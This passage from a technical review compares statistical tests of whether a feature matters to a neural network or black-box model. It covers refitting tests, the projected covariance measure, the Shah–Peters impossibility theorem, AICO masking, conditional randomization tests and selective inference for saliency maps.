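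Verdinelli and Wasserman mention the mean squared derivative, which Alexander Samarov proposed in 1993, as another measure that their methods could cover. They work it out only for models with a restricted shape. In the simplest of these, the outcome is βxⱼ plus an unknown function of the other features, so λⱼ is β². An analyst who assumes this shape could test β directly, without squaring it. For an unrestricted f0, the slope estimates would still have to be accurate enough to make the bias negligible, even with a wider interval.

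### Separate samples for separate terms

The removal effect is the difference between two prediction errors. Each error has a nonzero influence function, but under the null the two functions are identical and cancel. Brian Williamson and colleagues therefore estimate the two errors on separate halves of the data, so their random variations no longer cancel and the difference is approximately normal. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that this amounts to adding noise of order 1/√n, and it reduces power in much the same way.

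The squared derivative is not naturally a difference of two such terms. An analyst could create one by adding the outcome's variance on one half of the data and subtracting its variance on the other half, but this would just be an indirect way of adding noise.

Splitting can also introduce bias. *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) tests whether a treatment affects everyone equally, using a variance that is zero if it does. The correction for that variance relies on the fitted models' errors cancelling between its two terms. If the analyst trains separate models for the two terms, the errors can differ by almost n^(−1/4). The leftover bias may not vanish when multiplied by √n, so the normal approximation can fail even though the statistic now has enough variance.

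### Testing many directions

The weighted average slopes suggest a better repair. For any function w that is zero at the edges, the influence function of E[w(X)D(X)] is

wD − E[wD] + (αw − ∂w/∂xⱼ)(Y − f0).

Under the zero-gradient null, the first two terms vanish but the third does not, because it contains w instead of the unknown slope. Each weighted average therefore has an ordinary normal distribution under the null. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of E[wD] over all w with E[w²] = 1 is √λⱼ. An analyst can therefore look for a non-zero squared gradient by testing many functions w together and comparing the largest result with the distribution of that maximum under the null.

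Testing the largest of several t ratios requires a higher threshold. With the two functions used above for the straight line and the parabola, the two t ratios are independent in large samples, and the 5% threshold for the larger one rises from 1.96 to 2.24. With 100 independent directions, it is about 3.5. To have a 50% chance of detection, an effect along just one of those directions must then be about 1.8 times as large as it would need to be if the analyst had known which direction to test. This factor does not grow with the sample size when the set of directions is fixed, whereas the loss from widening the interval does.

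*Nonparametric inference on non-negative dissimilarity measures at the boundary* (Hudson, 2023) develops a general theory of this kind and applies it to the improvement in fit from adding a feature. For each direction in a large family, the analyst measures how much a small step in that direction improves the fit, then takes the largest improvement. Under the null, n times this maximum has a well-defined limiting distribution. To approximate it, the analyst multiplies each sample's estimated contribution by a random sign, recomputes the maximum and repeats this many times, without refitting a model.

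Hudson compared this test with the sample-splitting method on simulated data with three correlated features, one of them irrelevant, and sample sizes from 100 to 3,200. Hudson's test had more power. It rejected the true null too often in small samples, but its size approached the stated level as the sample grew. The theory also restricts how complex the fitted models can be, which rules out boosted trees. Hudson leaves a cross-fitted version to future work.

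Under Horel and Giesecke's conditions, a feature that does not improve the fit also has a zero gradient, so Hudson's test also tests the zero-gradient null, although it uses no derivatives. Hudson's general theory also covers the squared distance between an unknown function and a fixed one. This distance is λⱼ if the unknown function is the slope of f0 and the fixed one is zero, but Hudson does not work out this case.

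A version for gradients looks feasible because the same estimate of α would work for every w. But the product of the errors in fn and in the weight would have to be small for all directions at once, and the analyst would have to choose the family of functions w. If that family contained only slowly varying functions, the test could miss a rapid ripple even when the ripple made λⱼ large.

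## Tests that refit the model, and the limits on any test

An analyst can avoid slopes by training one model with the feature and another without it, then testing whether the first predicts new data better. Under Horel and Giesecke's conditions, this also tests the zero-gradient null, because a feature has a zero gradient if removing it has no effect. However, the difference between the two models' errors, like the squared gradient, is degenerate when the feature is irrelevant, so the usual normal approximation fails.

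### Training with and without the feature

Ben Dai, Xiaotong Shen and Wei Pan developed two tests of this kind in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*. Their null hypothesis, "risk invariance", is that the best possible predictions have the same expected loss with and without a feature or group of features. With squared error, this means the removal effect is zero. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is equivalent to conditional independence. If the loss is the share of misclassified cases, the hypothesis is weaker than conditional independence. A feature that raises an applicant's probability of default from 10% to 30% does not change the more likely outcome, so it could count as irrelevant.

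The one-split test has four steps:

1. Divide the data into an estimation set of n samples and an inference set of m samples.
2. Train one network on the estimation set and a second on a copy in which the feature has the same value, such as zero, in every row.
3. For each inference sample, subtract the second network's loss from the first's and add a normal random number with standard deviation ρ.
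4. Divide the average of these m values by its standard error. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below this ratio.

The added noise keeps the standard error from becoming too small. Under the null, the two networks make nearly the same predictions, so the difference between their losses varies little from sample to sample. But one network usually trains slightly better than the other, and this bias may shrink no faster than the spread of the differences. Without the noise, the one-split test rejected a true null in 8% of simulated data sets with 2,000 samples, 11% with 6,000 and 19% with 10,000. With the noise, the rates were between 5% and 6%.

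The noise is enough only if the inference set is not too large. If the bias shrinks like n^(−γ), m must grow more slowly than n^(2γ). Since γ is unknown, Dai, Shen and Pan offer a cautious rule under which m grows only with the logarithm of n. In their illustration, the rule leaves 1,664 of 100,000 samples for inference. Alternatively, they suggest trying several splits and values of ρ on data with the feature shuffled, and using the smallest values that keep the estimated size at or below 5%. This gives more power, but when features are correlated the estimated size may be too low, because shuffling removes the feature's correlation with the others.

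The two-split test evaluates the two networks on separate halves of the inference set so that their random errors do not cancel, and it adds no noise.

Dai, Shen and Pan compared the tests on data with 100 features, using the shuffling rule. They tested one group of features in which only some mattered and another in which all did.

| Test | Samples | Size | Power, some features relevant | Power, all features relevant |
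|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-split | 2,000 | 4.3% | 25% | 85% |
| One-split | 10,000 | 4.9% | 89% | 100% |
| Two-split | 2,000 | 5.0% | 11% | 31% |
| Two-split | 10,000 | 4.0% | 19% | 75% |

With 10,000 samples, repeating the one-split test on five random splits and combining the p-values raised the power for the harder group from 89% to 100%. The combined test had a size of 4.5%.

These sizes depend on how well the networks fit. When the fitted networks had half as many units per layer as the network that generated the data, the size of the one-split test rose to 6.7% and that of its combined version to 14%. Networks that are too small have some error that more data does not remove, and this error may differ with and without the feature.

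### Separate samples for the two models

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's importance as the loss of predictive performance when that feature is withheld. The analyst can measure performance by the share of variance explained, classification accuracy or several other criteria.

This quantity is easier to estimate than an average derivative. The expected squared error of fn exceeds that of f0 by the mean squared distance between the two functions. If the root mean squared distance shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the excess shrinks faster than 1/√n and needs no correction.

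To test for zero importance, the analyst might divide the data into ten parts, using five to evaluate models trained with the feature and the other five to evaluate models trained without it. Each model is trained on data outside the part used to evaluate it. The analyst then divides the difference in average performance by its standard error and rejects zero importance at the 5% level if the ratio exceeds 1.645. The same procedure can test whether importance exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 1% of the variance, which is useful with large data sets.

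Williamson and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets at each of several sample sizes from 100 to 4,000. For every learning method, the test's false positive rate stayed near 5% when they evaluated models on held-out data, but was too high when they reused the training data. They describe the power as high at every sample size, but the relevant feature was easy to detect because withholding it lowered the best possible accuracy by 24 percentage points.

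Using separate samples makes weaker effects harder to detect. Suppose 10,000 samples are available for evaluation, both models are perfect, the errors are normal with variance 1, and an independent standard normal feature has slope β. If each model has its own 5,000 samples, the difference between their mean squared errors has a standard error of about 0.028. The test then has a 50% chance of detecting a slope of about 0.22, eleven times the slope that a t-test detects with the same probability. The one-split test is more sensitive because it uses all 10,000 samples for both models. It has a 50% chance of detecting a slope of about 0.13 with ρ = 1 and about 0.03 with ρ = 0.01.

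Lundborg and colleagues show that this loss grows with the sample size. Comparing errors on separate samples can detect only removal effects of order 1/√n or larger, whereas the best tests for a linear model detect effects of order 1/n. They also point out that the normal approximation for Williamson and colleagues' test fails when the outcome is unrelated to all the features together, because each of the two performance estimates then has a degenerate distribution.

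### The projected covariance measure

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proposes a different test, the generalised covariance measure, which is based on residuals. The analyst predicts both the outcome and feature j from the other features, multiplies the two residuals for each sample, and tests whether the average product is zero. Like the signed average derivative, this average can be zero for a feature that matters, such as one with a symmetric U-shaped effect.

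The projected covariance measure of Lundborg and colleagues replaces feature j with a learned function of all the features:

1. On one half of the data, train a model on all the features. Predict its output from the other features alone and subtract. The difference estimates what feature j adds to the prediction.
2. Divide this difference by an estimate of the error variance, to give less weight to regions where the outcome is noisy. Call the resulting function g.
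3. On the other half of the data, fit one model that predicts the outcome from the other features and one that predicts g from them.
4. Multiply the two residuals for each sample and divide the average product by its standard error. Reject at the 5% level if the ratio exceeds 1.645.

For X₁ in Horel and Giesecke's simulation, g would be close to a multiple of X₁² − 1/3, and the product of g and the outcome's residual would be positive on average. The projected covariance measure can use the ordinary threshold because it uses half of the data to choose a single direction, whereas Hudson's test searches many directions.

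If feature j is irrelevant, g estimates a function that is zero everywhere, but the degeneracy does not return. To see why in a linear case, suppose g is feature j times a small spurious slope, say 0.01. The residual of g is then 0.01 times the residual of feature j. This factor multiplies both the average product and its standard error, so it cancels from the ratio. Only the sign of the slope remains, and it comes from independent data, so the ratio is still approximately standard normal.

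For flexible models, the main condition is that the product of the mean squared errors of the two regressions in step 3 must shrink faster than 1/n. The second error is measured relative to the variance of g's residual, because g shrinks under the null. Roughly, the functions being estimated in both regressions need half as many derivatives as there are other features. A poor estimate of g mostly reduces power and does not make the test invalid. The theory for the recommended version also generally requires that removing a single sample change the outcome regression very little.

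In a linear model, the test can detect removal effects as small as order 1/n, as the t-test can. For functions of d features with s derivatives, Lundborg and colleagues prove that a spline version with extra sample splits detects effects of order n^(−4s/(4s+d)), and that no test that controls its false positive rate over the same class can detect effects of smaller order. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 0.0002 for eight features, six derivatives and 100,000 samples, compared with 0.003 for 1/√n.

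In simulations with 2,500 repetitions per setting, the irrelevant feature and the outcome both depended on a third feature through the same wave-shaped function. A kernel test and a test using the standard p-values from an additive model rejected the true null far too often. The projected covariance measure rejected it about 5% of the time in the larger samples, and averaging the measure over six splits made it conservative. In another experiment, with random forests and 10,000 to 40,000 samples, the spread of the errors depended on the tested feature, which Horel and Giesecke's theory does not allow. The averaged version still controlled its false rejection rate, and among the methods compared, only the projected covariance measure had good power against all three kinds of effect. These experiments did not include neural networks.

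Lee and Zhang avoid splitting the data. They predict the outcome from the other features with a single sieve fit, then measure whether samples with similar features have similar residuals. The statistic estimates

−E[e e′ ‖X − X′‖],

where e and e′ are the residuals of two independent samples and ‖X − X′‖ is the distance between their features. It is zero when the residuals have mean zero at every combination of features and positive otherwise. Its null distribution depends on the data, so they approximate it with a bootstrap. Unlike the projected covariance measure, their theory requires errors that are independent of the features.

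### Refitting compared with gradients

Discete features cause no special difficulty for these tests, because one can always withhold a yes/no feature or the month of sale. Williamson and colleagues applied their method to amino-acid features of 611 HIV viruses, where a gradient with respect to an amino-acid category would have had no clear meaning. They found that a group of binding sites helped predict resistance to an antibody beyond what geographic region could predict (p-value about 7 × 10⁻⁹).

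Refitting also gives a clear answer when features duplicate one another, although the analyst may have to test them as a group. Dai, Shen and Pan tested whether regions of the face help in recognising expressions, using 11,709 images. The one-split test gave p-values of 0.158 for the left eye and 0.355 for the right, but 0.006 for both together, because each eye adds little when the other is visible. The same would apply to the three assessed values in the house-price data.

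When features are merely correlated, the null is well defined for both approaches. Training on the real data also preserves the correlations, which shuffling a column destroys. Correlation still reduces power, because the other features can replace much of what the withheld feature contributed.

Because refitting tests need only predictions, they work with deep networks, decision trees and functions with kinks. They also avoid the hardest step in the gradient theory, controlling the slopes of a network trained only to match function values. But they are still sensitive to poor training. If badly fitted networks caused the erratic leave-one-out scores in Horel and Giesecke's experiment with correlated features, the poor fit could have looked like evidence about the missing feature in a refitting test.

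The gradient test needs much less computation. For the house-price model with 68 features, it requires one trained network. Williamson and colleagues' test with ten parts would require 345 models, even if the five full models were reused for every feature. For each split, the projected covariance measure requires three regressions per feature and two shared ones, so six splits would take 1,236 regressions. The one-split test usually trains two networks per feature in each of two or three rounds. With 10,000 samples, each test took Dai, Shen and Pan about 66 seconds.

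These numbers are manageable for small networks, but Giesecke and colleagues call retraining for every feature prohibitive when a model has many. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) applies Williamson and colleagues' framework with lazy training, which approximates retraining with a linear adjustment to an already trained network. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) builds on the same framework to select among many features.

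### Why no test works for every distribution

All of these tests assume something about the data, whether smoothness or accurate regressions. Shah and Peters proved that tests of conditional independence need some such assumption. Suppose that the features and the outcome have a joint density, and that a test has size at most 5% over all such distributions that satisfy the null. Then its power is at most 5% against every alternative, at every sample size, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

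The proof relies on hiding one feature inside another. Suppose house prices depend on the distance to the nearest station, and some test detects this dependence with probability 60%.

1. Take a house with a floor area of 83.4175 square metres that is 0.62 kilometres from a station. Keep the first two decimals of the floor area and write the digits of the distance after them, which gives 83.4162.
2. Do the same for every house in the population. Round the distance to the hidden digits and add a little fresh noise to all the variables, so that they have a density but the hidden digits remain readable.
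3. In the altered population, floor area reveals the rounded distance. The rest of the recorded distance is unrelated noise, so distance carries no further information about the price once floor area is known. The null hypothesis is true.
4. Hide the digits further along, and the altered data come as close to the original data as one likes. The test therefore rejects with a probability near 60% in the altered population too, although the null is true there.

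A test with 60% power against one alternative therefore has a size of about 60% or more. A more elaborate test that looks for hidden digits in a particular place does not avoid this problem. There are many ways to hide the digits, with little overlap between the resulting data sets, and Shah and Peters show that for any given test, at least one of these ways goes undetected.

The theorem holds even if all the variables are bounded, but it requires the other features to be continuous. If the only other feature were a yes/no variable, the analyst could test for ordinary independence within each of its two groups, using permutation tests with a guaranteed size. The difficulty therefore comes from conditioning on a continuous feature.

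### Pointwise and uniform validity

A large-sample guarantee can take two forms. A test is pointwise valid if, for each distribution P that satisfies the null,

the limit of P(reject) as n grows is at most 5%.

It is uniformly valid if

the limit of the largest P(reject) over all P in the null is at most 5%.

Under pointwise validity, the sample size a test needs can vary across distributions without an upper bound. So at every n, the test may reject far more than 5% of the time under some null distribution. Uniform validity means that one sufficiently large sample size is enough for every distribution in the class.

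Lundborg and colleagues cite the ordinary t-test as an example of the difference. Suppose an insurer earns about 1 on almost every contract but loses 9,999 on one contract in 10,000, so the average profit is zero. A sample of 1,000 contracts has a 90% chance of containing no losses. The profits then look almost constant and clearly positive, so the t-test rejects the true hypothesis that the average profit is zero. A sample of many millions would solve the problem for this insurer, but not for one with sufficiently rarer and larger losses. Over all distributions with finite variance, the t-test is pointwise valid, but its largest rate of rejecting a true hypothesis approaches 100%.

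An analyst can restore the t-test's uniform validity by limiting how extreme the outcomes may be. Lundborg and colleagues argue that conditional independence has no comparable standard restriction, so the class of distributions a test covers matters more.

### What the theorem means for the zero-gradient null

Lundborg and colleagues note that the theorem extends to conditional mean independence. A valid test of that hypothesis is also a valid test of conditional independence, so its power cannot exceed its level either.

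The same argument applies to the zero-gradient null if it states only that f0 does not change with feature j. In the altered population, the average price depends only on floor area, so the derivative with respect to distance is zero. Requiring f0 to be smooth and the density to be positive helps only if the analyst also sets limits on both. For any sample size, one can replace a conditionally independent distribution with a smooth, positive one that is also conditionally independent and that no test could reliably distinguish from the original.

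The theorem does not apply when the null hypothesis fixes a Sobolev bound B and a minimum density. To recover the hidden digits, f0 would have to rise and fall sharply within every hundredth of a square metre, which a fixed bound rules out. The theorem is only an analogy here, but it helps explain why the gradient theory needs a bound that must come from outside knowledge.

Every useful test relies on some restriction of this kind:

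| Test | Main restriction | Validity in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Horel and Giesecke | Sobolev norm of f0 at most B, positive density, independent errors | Pointwise, if the limit theorem holds |
| Dai, Shen and Pan | Difference between the networks' excess losses shrinks fast enough for the chosen split | Pointwise |
| Williamson and colleagues | Both models converge faster than n^(−1/4), and the features have some joint predictive value | Pointwise |
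| Lundborg and colleagues | Product of two regression errors shrinks faster than 1/n | Uniform over distributions where this holds uniformly |
| Mandel and Barnett | Tested feature independent of the others | Exact at every sample size, with the corrected p-value formula |

Restrictions on regression error are easier to judge than a bound on high-order derivatives. An analyst can test which of several learning methods predicts best on held-out data, although this does not show how far the best one is from f0.

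Hidden digits are also an unlikely cause of false positives in real data. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) traces the excess false positives of a widely used kernel test mainly to errors in estimating conditional means. Settings that improved the test's power also tended to raise its false positive rate. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) reaches a compatible result for tests that monitor data as they arrive. Their excess false positives stay limited over a finite period if the estimates of these means are accurate enough, but the known convergence rates can be slow.

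An analyst who knows how the tested feature is distributed given the others does not need an accurate model of the outcome. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is then testable, because the theorem depends on the freedom to change the relation between the features. A researcher who assigned the feature at random knows this distribution. With observational data, the analyst has to estimate it, and errors in the estimate can again produce false positives.

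## Tests that hold the trained network fixed

After training, an analyst can treat the network as a fixed function and apply it to data not used in training. The only randomness then comes from the new samples or from resampled inputs, so the test needs no convergence rate, Sobolev bound or theory of training. The fitted network's gradient is practically never exactly zero, so testing for that is pointless. Researchers have instead tested how much a network's accuracy depends on a feature, whether its predictions reveal a relation in the population, and whether a region it highlights in an image differs from its surroundings.

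### Masking a feature

Giesecke and colleagues, who include both authors of the 2020 gradient test, call their method AICO, for "add-in covariates". Their July 2026 version has four steps:

1. Train a network f on one part of the data and set the other N samples aside.
2. In each held-out sample, replace the value of feature j with a reference value, such as the feature's average in the training data.
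3. Subtract the loss of the original prediction from the loss of the masked one. The difference is the "feature effect" for that sample.
4. Count the samples with a positive effect and compare the count with the number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin.

With squared error, the feature effect is

Δ = (f(masked x) − Y)² − (f(x) − Y)²,

which is positive when masking makes the prediction worse. For a yes/no feature, the analyst flips the value. For a category, the reference is the most common value other than the sample's own.

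The null hypothesis is that the median of Δ is zero or less, over new samples from the population and with the network held fixed. If the median is exactly zero, each held-out sample has an even chance of a positive effect. Because the samples are independent, the number of positive effects then has the same distribution as the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses.

Suppose there are 20 held-out houses, and masking the year of construction makes the prediction worse for 14 of them. Rejecting at 15 or more would give a size of 0.0207, the probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. Rejecting at 14 or more would give a size of 0.0577, which is above 5%. AICO always rejects at 15 or more, and at exactly 14 it rejects with probability 0.793. The probability of exactly 14 heads is 0.0370, so the size is 0.0207 + 0.793 × 0.0370, or exactly 5%.

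The p-value is random in the same way. For 14 houses, it is a uniform draw between 0.0207 and 0.0577. Giesecke and colleagues suggest reporting this interval instead of making the draw. The upper end of the interval is a valid p-value without any randomization. With 500,000 held-out samples, the interval is at most about 0.001 wide, so the draw barely changes the p-value.

### What the p-value is exact about

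This guarantee holds at every sample size and for any network, however badly trained. It requires only independent held-out samples and feature effects with a continuous distribution and a single median. But it applies only to the particular network, loss function and reference value used, and the null hypothesis does not involve the regression function f0.

For an irrelevant feature that is independent of the others, the difference usually makes the test conservative. If the network has a small spurious slope in that feature, masking the feature removes a useless term from the prediction and tends to improve it, so the median effect is negative. Giesecke and colleagues ran 2,000 trials, each with a million training samples and 500,000 held-out samples. For each of five such features, AICO rejected its null at the 5% level in at most two of the trials.

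The test is also reasonably sensitive to real effects. Suppose the network is perfect, the errors are normal with variance 1, and an independent standard normal feature has slope β. Masking it with its average then makes the prediction worse with probability

1/2 + arctan(β/2)/π.

With 10,000 held-out samples, AICO has a 50% chance of detecting a slope of about 0.05. A t-test has the same chance at a slope of 0.02, and the refitting test with separate samples at a slope of 0.22.

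Because the test uses the median, it can miss a feature that matters a lot for a few samples. Suppose the distance to a river affects prices only in a flood zone that contains 2% of houses. The distance is standard normal, its slope in the zone is 5, and the errors again have variance 1. The network gets this slope right but has a spurious slope of 0.1 everywhere else. Masking the distance makes the prediction worse for about 88% of houses in the zone and 48.4% of the others, or 49.2% overall. The median effect is therefore negative, and AICO will reject at most 5% of the time, no matter how many houses the analyst collects. Yet the removal effect is 0.5, half the error variance.

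AICO can miss a feature even when it affects a larger group. If a decision-tree model used the distance only in a zone with 30% of houses, masking the distance would leave the other 70% of predictions unchanged. AICO does not count an effect of exactly zero as positive, so it would still fail to reject the null hypothesis.

Correlated features can cause the opposite problem. In the earlier two-feature example, a penalty on large coefficients makes the relevant feature's slope too small and gives the irrelevant feature a small slope that partly compensates. If the true slope and the error variance are both 1, masking the irrelevant feature makes predictions worse for about 51.3% of samples. With 15,000 held-out samples, AICO would reject about 95% of the time. The rejection is correct for this network, which predicts better with the irrelevant feature as a proxy, but the zero-gradient null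 is true.

Masking can also create unusual inputs. In the 2,000 trials, two irrelevant features had a correlation of 0.85, and AICO rejected the null for each in about 6% of trials. Giesecke and colleagues explain that setting one of them to its average while the other keeps an extreme value produces a combination that was rare in the training data, so the network's predictions for it are unreliable. When they averaged three networks and used a reference value predicted from the other features, AICO rejected the null once across both features in 2,000 trials.

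A lender that must say which facts its model relies on may want to test the model rather than f0. Giesecke and colleagues tested a credit model on 7,500 held-out cardholders in Taiwan. Marital status, sex, age and six measures of past repayment were significant at the 1% level, but age had a median effect of only 0.0004, compared with 0.15 for the latest repayment status. None of the bill or payment amounts was significant, and masking the latest payment amount improved the prediction for most cardholders. That amount could still help the model recognise the minority who default.

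Independence is harder to defend in their application to mortgages. They combine each loan's monthly records into a single effect, which deals with dependence within a loan. But all 46,890 loans in the test data were exposed to the same history of national mortgage rates between 2010 and 2022. The p-value for the national mortgage rate, about 6 × 10⁻⁶⁶, is calculated as if the loans were independent, so it probably overstates the evidence.

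### Drawing new values instead of one reference value

The conditional randomization test replaces a feature with random draws from its distribution given the other features. The null hypothesis is conditional independence, a statement about the population in which the network plays no part. With a fixed network, the analyst computes a score on held-out data, such as the network's accuracy, and then:

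1. draws a new value of feature j for each held-out sample, given that sample's other features, and leaves everything else in place;
2. recomputes the score with the same network;
3. repeats this B times and counts the resampled scores at least as high as the original, which gives a p-value by the same corrected formula as for shuffled columns.

If feature j carries no information about the outcome once the other features are known, then its distribution given those features stays the same when the outcome is also known. The recorded column is then one more draw from the distribution that produced the artificial columns, so the p-value is valid at any sample size, for any network and any score. A poor network only reduces power. Unlike shuffling, drawing columns this way also preserves the correlations between features.

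Under Horel and Giesecke's conditions, conditional independence is equivalent to the zero-gradient null. An analyst who knows the feature's conditional distribution can therefore test that null with a p-value that is valid in finite samples.

The analyst usually has to estimate this distribution, and a small error can matter. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus an error with variance 1, and an irrelevant standard normal feature has a correlation of 0.6 with x₁. The analyst draws the feature with the right spread but with a slope of 0.58 on x₁ instead of 0.6. If the score is the average product of the feature and the outcome, a 5% test with 10,000 samples rejects about 55% of the time. If the analyst first subtracts an accurate prediction based on x₁ from the outcome, the rate falls to almost exactly 5%, because what remains of the outcome is unrelated to x₁. A good model of the outcome can thus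 protect against moderate errors in the model of the feature.

Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, used TabPFN both to draw new values of the tested feature and to predict the outcome. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. It can predict a full distribution for any column of a new table without further training. The score was the average log probability density TabPFN gave to the held-out outcomes. Salem tested every feature in 11 kinds of simulated data, with 1,000 draws per test and five runs of each kind.

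The test found every relevant feature in eight of the 11 settings. In two settings with curves and interactions, it found 60% and 40% of the relevant features. It found none in a setting where a second feature nearly duplicated the only relevant one. The highest false positive rates were 10% and 7%, which Salem attributes to errors in the estimated feature distribution. But each setting had too few tests to be judged on its own, since 10% is two rejections in 20 tests and 7% is one in 15. Over all the settings, the reported rates amount to about eight rejections in 280 tests, or a reassuring 3%.

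### A gradient as the score

Any score gives a valid p-value, so the gradient statistic would too. But with a fixed network the test would have no power, because the average squared derivative on held-out data depends on the features and not on the outcomes. Given the other features, the artificial columns have the same distribution as the recorded column whether or not the feature matters, so a 5% test would reject 5% of the time either way.

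The score must depend on the outcomes. One way to ensure this is to train a new network on each resampled data set and compute its gradient statistic, as Mandel and Barnett do with shuffled columns. This would remove the false positives that correlation causes in their test if the analyst knows the conditional distribution. However, it would again require training hundreds of networks per feature.

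Using the derivative of the loss, as SurvNet does, takes less computation. This derivative depends on the outcome, so the network can stay fixed. With the network fixed, a low score would count as evidence that the feature matters, because replacing a useful feature with random draws makes the residuals larger, and the recorded column then tends to have a smaller score than the artificial ones.

### Accuracy and computing time

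Giesecke and colleagues compared AICO with three other tests in a simulation where 12 of the 19 features affect the outcome. Each of the 1,000 trials had 10,000 training samples and 5,000 held-out samples. The holdout randomization test is conditional randomization with a fixed network. The conditional permutation test is similar but rearranges the recorded values instead of drawing new ones. Both relied on estimated feature distributions. The leave-out test retrains the network without the feature being tested. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5% level for the seven features that do not affect the outcome.

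| Test | Five independent features | Two correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 0.3% to 0.8% | 4.5% to 4.9% |
| Holdout randomization | 4.1% to 5.9% | 4.5% to 6.0% |
| Conditional permutation | 4.2% to 7.7% | 5.3% to 7.4% |
| Leave-out | 9.0% to 10.1% | 11.8% to 12.5% |

All four tests detected all 12 relevant features in every trial, so the simulation doesn't measure their power against weak effects. Giesecke and colleagues present AICO's low false-positive rates as an advantage. Low rates are desirable, but these come from the negative median effect of a spurious slope, not from a more accurate null distribution. The holdout randomization test comes closest to its stated level.

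AICO did less well with a yes/no outcome. In 2,000 trials at the 1% level, it rejected the null for irrelevant features up to 3.5% of the time. A network trained on finite data can predict slightly better with an irrelevant feature, and AICO's own null is then false, so these rejections do not contradict the exactness result. To check that result, Giesecke and colleagues kept only fitted networks for which the median effect was zero or less, and tested each on 10,000 fresh data sets. The average rejection rate for every feature stayed at or below the stated level.

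AICO's clearest advantage is speed. Excluding the time to train the original network, it was more than 1,000 times faster than the next fastest method, the holdout randomization test. For the house-price model with 68 features, AICO would need one trained network and 69 rounds of prediction, while refitting tests would need hundreds of trained models.

### Salient regions in a single image

A doctor looking at one brain scan asks instead whether the region that a network highlights contains anything unusual. The analyst can't use one part of a single image to choose the region and another part to test it. If the network highlights a region partly because random noise made it bright, an ordinary test of its brightness will reuse that noise as evidence, which statisticians call double-dipping.

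Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, corrected for it with selective inference, which computes the p-value only over images for which the network would have chosen the same region. They model the scan as an unknown true image plus normal noise with known variance, and compare it with a reference scan from a healthy person. The region comes from class activation mapping, which scores each part of an image by its contribution to the predicted class. They offer two null hypotheses:

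- The average true brightness within the region is the same in both scans.
- The true brightness of every pixel in the region is the same in both scans.

For the first null, the test statistic is the standardised difference in average brightness, z. Holding the rest of the data fixed, the analyst varies z and records the values for which the network still selects the same region. The null distribution is a normal distribution restricted to those values. Suppose the observed z is 2.5 and the network selects this region only when z exceeds 2. The ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.012. The selective p-value is the probability that z exceeds 2.5 given that it exceeds 2, which is 0.0062/0.0228, or about 0.27.

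Finding those values is feasible because many image networks are piecewise linear. As z changes, each pixel's score follows a series of straight segments, so the analyst can solve for where it crosses the threshold. For one tumour-free scan, Miwa and colleagues got an ordinary p-value of 0.00 and a selective p-value of 0.78. For a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was 0.0002.

Later work extends the method to other networks and maps. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) tests regions chosen by Grad-CAM, a gradient-based version of class activation mapping. Its null is that the average true signal is the same inside and outside the region, so the test needs no reference scan. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) tests the same null for regions highlighted by an image transformer's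 attention map. Transformers are not piecewise linear, so Shiraishi and colleagues search a fine grid of z values instead. For a tumour-free scan, their selective p-value was 0.801, while the ordinary one was 0.000.

Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, applied the idea to brain-wave recordings, treating each short segment from one sensor as a node in a graph. Their null hypothesis is that the highlighted nodes and the nodes with low scores have the same average true signal. In simulations with pure noise, the selective test kept its false positive rate near 5%, while the ordinary test rejected far too often. A Bonferroni correction also controls the error, but it has to account for every possible selection. With 256 nodes, it multiplies each p-value by 3²⁵⁶, or about 10¹²².

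Nishino and colleagues stress that their guarantee holds however the network was trained, because the null concerns the true signal in the recording, not the network's response to it. A network with random weights might highlight the skull, which is brighter than the rest of the scan, and a test that compares the region with its surroundings would correctly reject the null. The small p-value would not show that the network can recognise tumours. If a tumour changed the texture of a region but not its average brightness, a null about averages would be true even if the network had detected the tumour correctly.

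### Units inside the network

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) tests hidden units instead of inputs. Its method, CUTTIE, checks whether a group of units in one layer carries information about the outcome that the other units in that layer do not. Each unit has a score for every sample, which can be its activation or a relevance score that traces the network's output for one class back to the unit.

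In the main application, the outcome is how accessible a stretch of DNA is in each of 12 cell types. To explain differences between cell types, the analyst centers each stretch's outcomes by subtracting their average over the 12 types, and centers the relevance scores in the same way. The null for activations is that the centered outcomes are independent of the group's activations, given the other units' activations. The null for relevance scores is that, for every cell type, the centered outcome is independent of the group's centered scores for that type, given the other units' centered scores for the same type.

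Testing every unit separately would miss units that nearly duplicate one another. CUTTIE therefore arranges the units of a layer in a tree, with strongly correlated units close together. It tests the whole layer first, and tests smaller groups within a group only if it has rejected the null for the larger one. In a layer of 32 units with an overall level of 5%, it tests the whole layer at 5%, a pair at 0.31% and a single unit at 0.16%. If each p-value is valid, the probability of any false rejection in the layer is at most 5%. The p-values come from Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure, so they are valid only in large samples and only if the regressions used to compute them are accurate.

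In simulations with known answers, the chance of making any false rejection stayed close to 5%. Simply choosing the units with the largest average scores included a wrong unit almost every time. In the DNA network, CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units, and several in the first layer matched known binding patterns of proteins active in the corresponding cell types.

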